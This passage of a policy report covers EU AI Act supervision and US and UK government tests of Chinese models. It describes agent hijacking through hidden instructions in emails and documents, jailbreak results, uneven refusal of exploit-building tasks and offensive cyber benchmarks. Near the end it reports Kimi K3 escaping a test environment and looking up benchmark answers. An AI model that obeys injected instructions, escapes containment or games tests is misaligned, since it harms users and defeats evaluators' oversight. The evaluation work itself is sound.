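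Information gathered through one route may still be usable in the other. Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it finds "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which also contains the duties for models. If inspectors looking into Marta find the language scores that Brackwater said it never kept, the Commission can probably use them in its case about the model. It might also use evidence of unexpected hacking skills to support a systemic-risk designation. But the AI Office has to state the purpose of an inspection, so a court might object if the Office's questions about Marta were only a pretext for studying the model.

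More duties would apply if Brackwater sold the app to schools for marking exams, which is a high-risk use. High-risk systems must meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and human oversight, so poor results in Lithuanian could be a violation. The AI Office can't enforce these duties yet because they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system sold before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards.

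### Products that other companies build on the model

The Lithuanian company that built a customer-service assistant on Brackwater's model didn't develop the model and doesn't belong to Brackwater's group, so the Lithuanian authority supervises the assistant. The AI Office still supervises the model.

The Lithuanian authority may need information that only Brackwater has. Under Article 75(3), which the Omnibus left unchanged, an authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks such information can ask the AI Office for help. The AI Office must supply, within 30 days, the information it considers relevant. A customer-service assistant is usually not high-risk, so the authority would have to rely on Article 88, which lets it ask the Commission to use its powers over models only where necessary and proportionate, and sets no deadline.

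The AI Office and national authorities must also cooperate on some general-purpose systems that customers can use directly for a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer could rank job applicants with a chatbot that a company built on a licensed model.

If the Danish parent complained about Marta to the Danish authority instead, the authority couldn't act against Brackwater. It could send the AI Office a reasoned request through Denmark's contact point for the AI Act, identifying the company, the facts and the rules the company may have broken. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying that it will use its powers or explaining why it won't. The investigation itself has no deadline.

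This procedure also depends on each country having a contact point. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of one, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

### Arguments about central supervision

EU lawmakers justified central supervision partly by the need for coherence. The Commission already supervises the models, and a fault in a chatbot may come from the model, the filters around it or both. With two supervisors, each could blame the part the other supervises. A single supervisor also spares companies up to 27 interpretations of the same rule.

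In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the EU's ban on AI nudification tools, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The AI Office can enforce the ban in all three countries, but only against the products it supervises. Many nudification apps probably use other companies' models, so national authorities remain responsible for them.

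A disadvantage is that complaints about small products may have to wait. Marta might be a serious matter for the Danish authority but a minor one for the AI Office, which also deals with OpenAI and Anthropic. If the AI Office declines to act, the Danish authority can't take over the case. The Omnibus requires that the AI Office have adequate resources, but subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

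The dividing line also has little to do with risk. If a competitor sold an identical homework app built on a licensed model, a national authority would supervise that app. The line makes more sense for the largest developers, whose chatbots have users in every member state. For a small provider with most of its customers in one country, the national authority may well be the better supervisor, if it has the necessary technical skills.

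### No known investigation by December 2026

No investigation under Article 75a was publicly known by early December 2026. One could have been under way, because the AI Office must notify the company but doesn't have to announce the investigation. There had also been little time to open one, as the powers were four months old and the nudification ban had just taken effect.

The possible proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic seem to fall under the Act's rules for models. The Act exempts research, but Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who say the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The decision to open proceedings could slip to January. Such a case would concern how the companies manage their most advanced models, so inspecting ChatGPT or Claude as a consumer product would do little to settle it.

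## US government tests of DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and GLM models

Between September 2025 and mid-July 2026, CAISI published four assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. CAISI can't compel developers to open their models for testing, but it didn't need permission for these because all three companies had put their models' weights online. By December 2026 the EU could compel the provider of a model not classified as posing systemic risk to open it for testing, but no such test was publicly known.

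Some of these models may well not count as posing systemic risk under EU rules, since several build on DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, whose estimated training compute is about a third of the threshold. CAISI chose them to find out how far China's best models were behind America's and how safe they were to use, not because of their EU status.

### What CAISI may do and what it can't compel

CAISI belongs to NIST, a standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessing American and "adversary" systems. None of these tasks gives CAISI the right to demand a model or a document, or to fine a company that refuses.

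The centre is now called CAISSI, but it published all four assessments under its old name. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

CAISI needs developers' cooperation to test American models before release. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI (2026) wrote that developers frequently give it versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The Commerce Department later deleted the announcement of the new agreements from its website without explanation,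 but CAISI continued to operate, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

CAISI needs no agreement with the developer to test an open-weight model. It downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers, so the developers could not watch the tests or change the models during them. CAISI did not test the companies' own online services, which it warns might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

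CAISI can't make DeepSeek hand over its training data or computing records, explain a strange result, or submit its next model before release. If a Chinese developer stopped publishing its model weights, CAISI could test its models only as a customer, if at all.

Trump signed an executive order on AI oversight on 2 June 2026, according to O'Brien's (2026) *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. Officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI (2026) still announced its results for GLM-5.2 on 17 July, so either the pause was short or it didn't apply to Chinese models.

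In September, six American companies signed an accord with Trump, committing to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The commitments are voluntary and create no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The accord therefore gave CAISI no power to compel the six companies, and no Chinese developer signed it.

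### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI's first assessment covered three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. It solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1 in software engineering and hacking.

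The agent hijacking tests produced a more worrying result. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. In a hijacking attack, as CAISI explains, someone hides malicious instructions in data the agent may read. For instance, an agent sorting a user's inbox might open an email containing instructions to send the user's password to a stranger.

Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. CAISI's announcement gives only the ratio, so the rates could be 12% and 1%, or 60% and 5%. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email.

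CAISI also tested the models' safeguards with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to keep a model from refusing it. R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. On politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

These weaknesses affect more people as more developers build on the models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

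### Kimi K2 Thinking, late 2025

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI published its evaluation on 12 December. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The table shows CAISI's scores for the main models in both assessments, as the percentage of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
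|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
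| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

The word "modest" fits most of these numbers, but it hardly describes the 14-point gain on CVE-Bench. Kimi K2 Thinking also scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests. It remained clearly behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on long practical tasks, such as breaking into a system or repairing a program.

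CAISI expanded its set of political questions for this test and asked them in four languages. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, about as many as R1-0528's did. In English they matched 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic very few. An evaluator who tested the model only in English would miss most of the censorship. Because the question set is larger, these percentages aren't comparable with the DeepSeek results from September.

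A month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. The published evaluation includes no results for hijacking or jailbreaks, so a company can learn much less from it about the risks of using the model than it could from the earlier evaluation of DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

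CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, mathematics and abstract reasoning. V4 Pro was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, but was about eight months behind the American frontier.

The gap varied widely by field. V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems in OTIS-AIME 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, solved 100%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. On PortBench, a benchmark CAISI built in which models have to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

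### From test scores to a lag in months

Scores like these are hard to combine because five points on an easy test don't mean the same as five points on a hard one, and a simple average would depend on how many easy tests it included. CAISI therefore uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. The method treats the models as students and the benchmark tasks as exam questions.

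CAISI first collects the results of many models on many tasks. For the V4 Pro assessment it used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It then assumes that each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of success. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is two units higher, the chance is 88%.

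A computer estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. In the V4 Pro assessment, CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field, so a field with thousands of questions couldn't dominate the result.

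CAISI also used the method to estimate V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, because the model had attempted only some of the tasks. It estimated a score of 32% on the whole set from the model's results on the tasks it attempted and the difficulty of the rest.

CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. One unit of θ equals about 174 points. V4 Pro scored 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance.

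Finally, CAISI plots each model's points against its release date and draws a trend line through each country's frontier models, meaning those better than all of that country's earlier models. The horizontal distance between the American and Chinese lines is the time lag. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The statistical uncertainty is fairly small. CAISI rates V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 points. The American frontier rose by roughly 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, so 28 points is a little under a month of progress at that rate.

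The choice of tests matters more. A single ability score works best when models that do well on one kind of task also do well on others, and V4 Pro was uneven. It beat Opus 4.6 on OTIS-AIME 2025 by 97% to 92%, but lost on PortBench by 44% to 60%. A programmer might therefore notice a large lag behind Opus 4.6 that a mathematics student would not. CAISI chose the simplest version of item response theory because it is easy to use and predicts results well. More elaborate versions can account for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests or for tasks that separate strong from weak models unusually well.

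### GLM-5.2, July 2026

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The table combines results from the two 2026 assessments.

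| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) | 39% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 42% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No result |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 75% |
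| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 99% |

CAISI's estimates of China's lag, eight months in the first assessment and six in the second, don't show that the lag shrank. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on every benchmark used for both, except the hacking puzzles. CAISI had also changed its set of tests, and the results for GLM-5.2 don't include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro did badly.

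CAISI added a harder hacking test, ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets a vulnerable version and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, against 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. (Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 32% soon afterwards, as CAISI found.)

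Z.ai's model, GLM-5.2, resisted agent hijacking much better than DeepSeek's had in 2025. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and chose the most effective one for each situation, but none succeeded. A developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, so CAISI also had an automated system invent new ones. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

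GLM-5.2's safeguards were inconsistent. CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with a cyberattack, and the model refused most of them even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, each with up to 300 messages, it never refused to build the attack. The safeguards evidently react to how a request sounds. This problem is difficult for any developer because security professionals and criminals need help with much the same tasks.

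GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. It didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would still count against the model.

The comparison of safeguards also puts open-weight models at a disadvantage. CAISI tested the American models with their companies' additional filters on, as they are for the public, and GLM-5.2 without any, as when someone runs it on their own computer. This choice is reasonable because people do run GLM-5.2 that way. CAISI didn't test a copy altered to stop refusing, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

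### Developers' scores and CAISI's

DeepSeek and Z.ai both published their own test results, and both gave a more favourable picture than CAISI did.

| Subject | Developer's account | CAISI's result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | On DeepSeek's data, similar to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old | Similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old |
| Coding ability of GLM-5.2 | Best open-source model, and between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | Probably the best open-weight model, but well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench |
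| GPQA-Diamond, both models | Scores published | Scores reproduced |
| Hacking, agent hijacking and safeguards of GLM-5.2 | No benchmark results published | Mixed results, as described above |

The third row matters most for judging the developers' honesty. CAISI ran the same science test as DeepSeek and Z.ai and got the same results. It also reproduced Z.ai's score on AIME 2026, a mathematics test. CAISI ran these checks to make sure it had set up the models correctly, but the matching results also suggest that the companies hadn't simply invented better numbers.

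Most of the disagreement about V4 Pro comes from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's data put it about two months behind, and CAISI's put it about eight. CAISI got its lower results mainly on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking puzzles. Developers prefer to publish tests on which their models do well. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

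Private tests may explain part of the difference. Questions from a public benchmark can leak into a model's training data, but CAISI has never published PortBench's tasks. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench, which might look like a sign of leaked questions.

However, OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern, scoring 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. PortBench may be harder, which would make differences between models clearer. V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. Leaked questions could explain the pattern, but CAISI's scores can't establish that they do.

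Test conditions also affect the results. CAISI gives each model a fixed token budget and standard software for using tools. It says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, software and budget. This applies to American models too. On the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI reported the higher scores, so at least in this case it gave the Chinese model favourable conditions.

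Z.ai also qualified its claim about coding, placing GLM-5.2 between the two Opus models "under similar token consumption", meaning when the models use about the same amount of text to reach an answer. This condition doesn't fully explain the discrepancy, because CAISI used the same token budget for every model in a given test.

The blank entry in the last row matters more for public safety than the disputes over coding. Z.ai told potential users how well GLM-5.2 writes software, but published no benchmark results on whether it helps hackers or whether an attacker can turn it against its user. The AI Act does not require providers of models not classified as posing systemic risk to run such tests.

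### Secret tests and the cost comparison

Outsiders can't check the results of a secret test. DeepSeek, for example, can't examine PortBench's tasks for faults. The same applies to CAISI's tests of hijacking and safeguards. CAISI keeps PortBench secret so that developers can't train on its tasks, and publishing a list of dangerous biological questions would have obvious drawbacks. In May 2026 CAISI said it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, which would help outsiders judge the design but not the individual tasks.

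Anyone with enough hardware can download V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 and repeat the public benchmarks, including the hacking puzzles on which GPT-5.5 was far ahead, so the main findings don't depend entirely on secret tests. A regulator that wanted to base a legal decision on such results would have to disclose more than CAISI does, because the company would have a right to defend itself.

The cost comparison in the 2025 assessment is easier to criticise. CAISI announced that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", based on one American model that cost 35% less on average for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, CAISI had paired V3.1 with a smaller American model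 to match their performance, and acknowledged the limits of the comparison.

Comparing models of similar ability makes sense, since few people would pay for GPT-5 if a much cheaper model did the job. But a result for one cheap American model doesn't support the headline claim that American models in general cost less.

CAISI explained its method more clearly in 2026. It excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This time the comparison favoured the Chinese model, and CAISI reported this in its main findings.

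Which model is cheaper still depends on the task. DeepSeek charged $1.74 for a million tokens of new input and $3.48 for a million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. If both models write the same amount, DeepSeek is cheaper for a short mathematics question with a long answer, and OpenAI is cheaper for a long contract with a one-line summary. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, so its cost figures exclude money spent on failed attempts.

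### Political framing and the focus on China

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said of the DeepSeek assessment that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In the same announcement, CAISI said more cautiously that the models' weaknesses "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security.

The scores support Lutnick only in part. V3.1 was far behind the best American models at hacking, but only about one point behind on general knowledge. It also beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the comparison, on six of the eight benchmarks in the first table above. A company that wanted to run a model on its own servers could reasonably have preferred V3.1 for its abilities, though its hijacking results were a good reason to hesitate.

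CAISI's other tasks make it harder for the centre to appear neutral. It has to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and help ensure American dominance of international standards. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists supporting the adoption of American AI and tracking the competition with China among its focus areas. These goals give CAISI a reason to emphasise some findings over others, but they don't make its measurements wrong, and it did publish results that favoured Chinese models.

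CAISI examines Chinese models partly because Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed it to study the leading ones and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of their censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Another reason is that anyone can download these models without the American government having seen them first. CAISI has published less about American models, which it often tests confidentially and mentions in these assessments mainly for comparison. As a result, readers can learn more about the weaknesses of GLM-5.2 than about those of many American models with far more users.

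Some members of Congress want CAISI to publish more about China. Senator Ted Budd's office took up the subject in its *CAISI Letter* (2026), after the reported pause in June. The office wrote that open findings benefit future researchers and that CAISI has had a leading role in showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in an August letter to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, although the Action Plan called for them (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The assessments of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no such results, and neither gives a reason. Khanna also criticised the turnover in CAISI's leadership, where one head left in April after four days and the next resigned in July after three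 months.

The government has also kept its plans for reviewing American models secret. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of organisations asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. They argued that Congress needs the framework to write good legislation and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews.

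### Testing for federal purchasing

The American government can influence developers as a customer even where it has no power to regulate them. In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI systems.

Under the memorandum, CAISI supplies testing tools and advises on methods. The GSA says CAISI helps it choose benchmarks, interpret scores and test models on real government work. The two bodies will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. CAISI (2026) says these resources will cover how to assess a system before adopting it and how to measure its performance afterwards.

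This kind of testing serves a different purpose from the assessments of Chinese models. An agency that wants to summarise thousands of letters from citizens needs to know whether a model omits important details and whether a malicious letter could hijack it. The agency has less reason to care how many months the model is behind the frontier, and a cheap, ordinary model may be the best choice.

The memorandum doesn't give CAISI a veto over purchases or require developers to submit models, but an agency can decline to buy a model if its developer won't cooperate with testing. This gives a developer that wants the contract a commercial reason to provide access. The incentive is weak for companies like DeepSeek and Z.ai, which are unlikely to expect much business from the US government.

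## The joint British and American cyber test of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. K3 was better at this than GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model for it, but far behind the best American models. Moonshot's next model, released three months later, was much closer to them.

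### Why the agencies tested K3 so early

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its filters. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, as UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. The institute therefore measures how many months open-weight models are behind closed ones, which is time that defenders can use to prepare. In July it put the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

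The gap mattered more than usual in 2026 because, in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability UK AISI had ever measured. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would match them between August and November. K3 was an obvious candidate because it scored close to the best Western models on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

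Neither agency could make Moonshot cooperate. UK AISI is part of the British government's technology department, but it has no statutory power to demand a model, inspect a developer's documents or delay a release. It relies on voluntary agreements with developers or on public access. CAISI is in much the same position.

That access was poor in July. The weights weren't public yet, so the agencies apparently worked with a hosted copy, and they ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They don't say who hosted the model or whether Moonshot knew about the tests. They could run K3 on their own computers only after the release, when the weights were available to everyone.

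### Two tests of hacking ability

In the first test, K3 had to attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 began with access to the network and had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

The second test was ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws that CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2. The table combines the agencies' results with more exact scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

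| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the most capable |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to the most severe level, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

An average of 17 steps doesn't mean K3 was halfway to success, because, as TechInformed points out, later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. The one complete attack also raised the average. The other nine attempts averaged about 15 steps.

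ExploitBench counts milestones, so K3's score of 32% doesn't mean that it broke a third of the targets. K3 never reached the last milestone, at which an attacker can run any program on the target. Small differences in the score mean little. The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a different score from the 21% that CAISI reported six days earlier, and doesn't explain the change.

K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. The agencies tested the closed American models with their companies' filters switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities. A criminal who signs up for one of those models would face the filters, and so may find K3 more useful despite its lower scores.

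### What the results support

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, if someone tells it to and gives it initial access to the network. The single complete attack is enough to support this conclusion, because it proves that such an attack is possible.

The result is much weaker evidence of how often K3 would succeed, because one success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. A low rate would also matter less in the simulation than in a real company. The simulated network has no defenders and there is no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed attempt uses up only computing power. In a real network, the first failure might alert someone who then locks the attacker out.

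The designers also deliberately built a route through the network, and a real network may not have one. The test therefore can't show that K3 could break into a well-defended company. It can't show how many real attacks to expect either, because that also depends on how many criminals use the model, how they first get in and how many companies have networks this weak.

The agencies called their assessment preliminary because it was narrow. They used a small set of benchmarks and estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. That estimate is less certain than those for the other models, which came from more tasks of more kinds. UK AISI planned to test K3 again after the weights came out, on the same basis as GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, which it had tested on simulated networks and 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level.

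More thorough testing might well have found more. UK AISI thought its setup slightly underestimated GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro because it hadn't tried to maximize their performance. The July assessment also covers only what K3 did when testers told it to attack something. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

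### Kimi K3's uncertain status in the EU

There isn't enough evidence to call K3 an ordinary model. The joint assessment doesn't cover EU law, and the Commission's list of models with systemic risk, which might have shown K3's classification, does not appear to be public.

K3's size doesn't settle whether its training compute passed 10^25 FLOP either. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the compute calculation includes only those active for each token. If Moonshot trained K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did Kimi K2, the total would pass 10^25 FLOP if more than about 108 billion parameters, just under 4% of the model, were active per token. With more training data, that number would be lower, so K3 could easily be above or below the threshold.

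Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the next release, K3.1 Pro, as K3 with much more computing used for later training. Under the Commission's guidelines, the two probably count as one model, so the extra computing would be added to the same total. K3 could therefore have been below the threshold in July and above it in October.

Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, alleged in July that Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model, according to The Decoder. If he is right, K3 gained some of its ability from computing that doesn't count towards the EU threshold.

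Moonshot may have to give the AI Office documents about K3 even if the model is not classified as posing systemic risk. K3's licence requires some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The Commission does not accept comparable terms as open source, so K3 probably doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption. If it doesn't, and if Moonshot offers K3 in the EU, the AI Office can ask for the model's technical documentation, including the results of any cyber tests that Moonshot ran.

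### Moonshot's own figures

Moonshot published a test result for K3's hacking ability in October, when it launched K3.1 Pro. The test used a benchmark that Moonshot had built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and passes only if its attack can run any program on the target.

K3 solved 33.3% of these tasks, according to Constantin. The two agencies had found no attack of this severity in 41 tasks. The results needn't conflict, because Chrome may be a harder target and Moonshot's hints may have helped. But Moonshot's own test suggests that K3 can write a complete attack, and someone who read only the agencies' figure might conclude that it can't.

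Moonshot also found that its models became steadily better at hacking with further training. It traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, it removed the security data from both stages but kept the general programming tasks (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

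Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. With three attempts per task, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the benchmark and the released one 81.0%. Developers rarely publish such comparisons, which help outsiders judge how much a measure achieved. The removal did not achieve much, since it reduced the 57-point gain from further training by fewer than ten points.

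Moonshot said it made the change to avoid publishing weights that push "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" further, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A model can meet that aim without being harmless. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own benchmark, K3.1 Pro also came below DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, though the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro would have beaten that model.

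This principle is reasonable for a single release, since criminals gain less from a model that adds little to what they already have. It is a weaker safeguard over time because the frontier keeps advancing, so a developer can follow the rule and still publish a more dangerous model every few months. Closed and open models also aren't equally available to criminals, a difference that "behind the frontier" leaves out.

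Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for instance by checking old software that nobody has reviewed for years. There is some evidence for this. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face used open-weight models to defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July.

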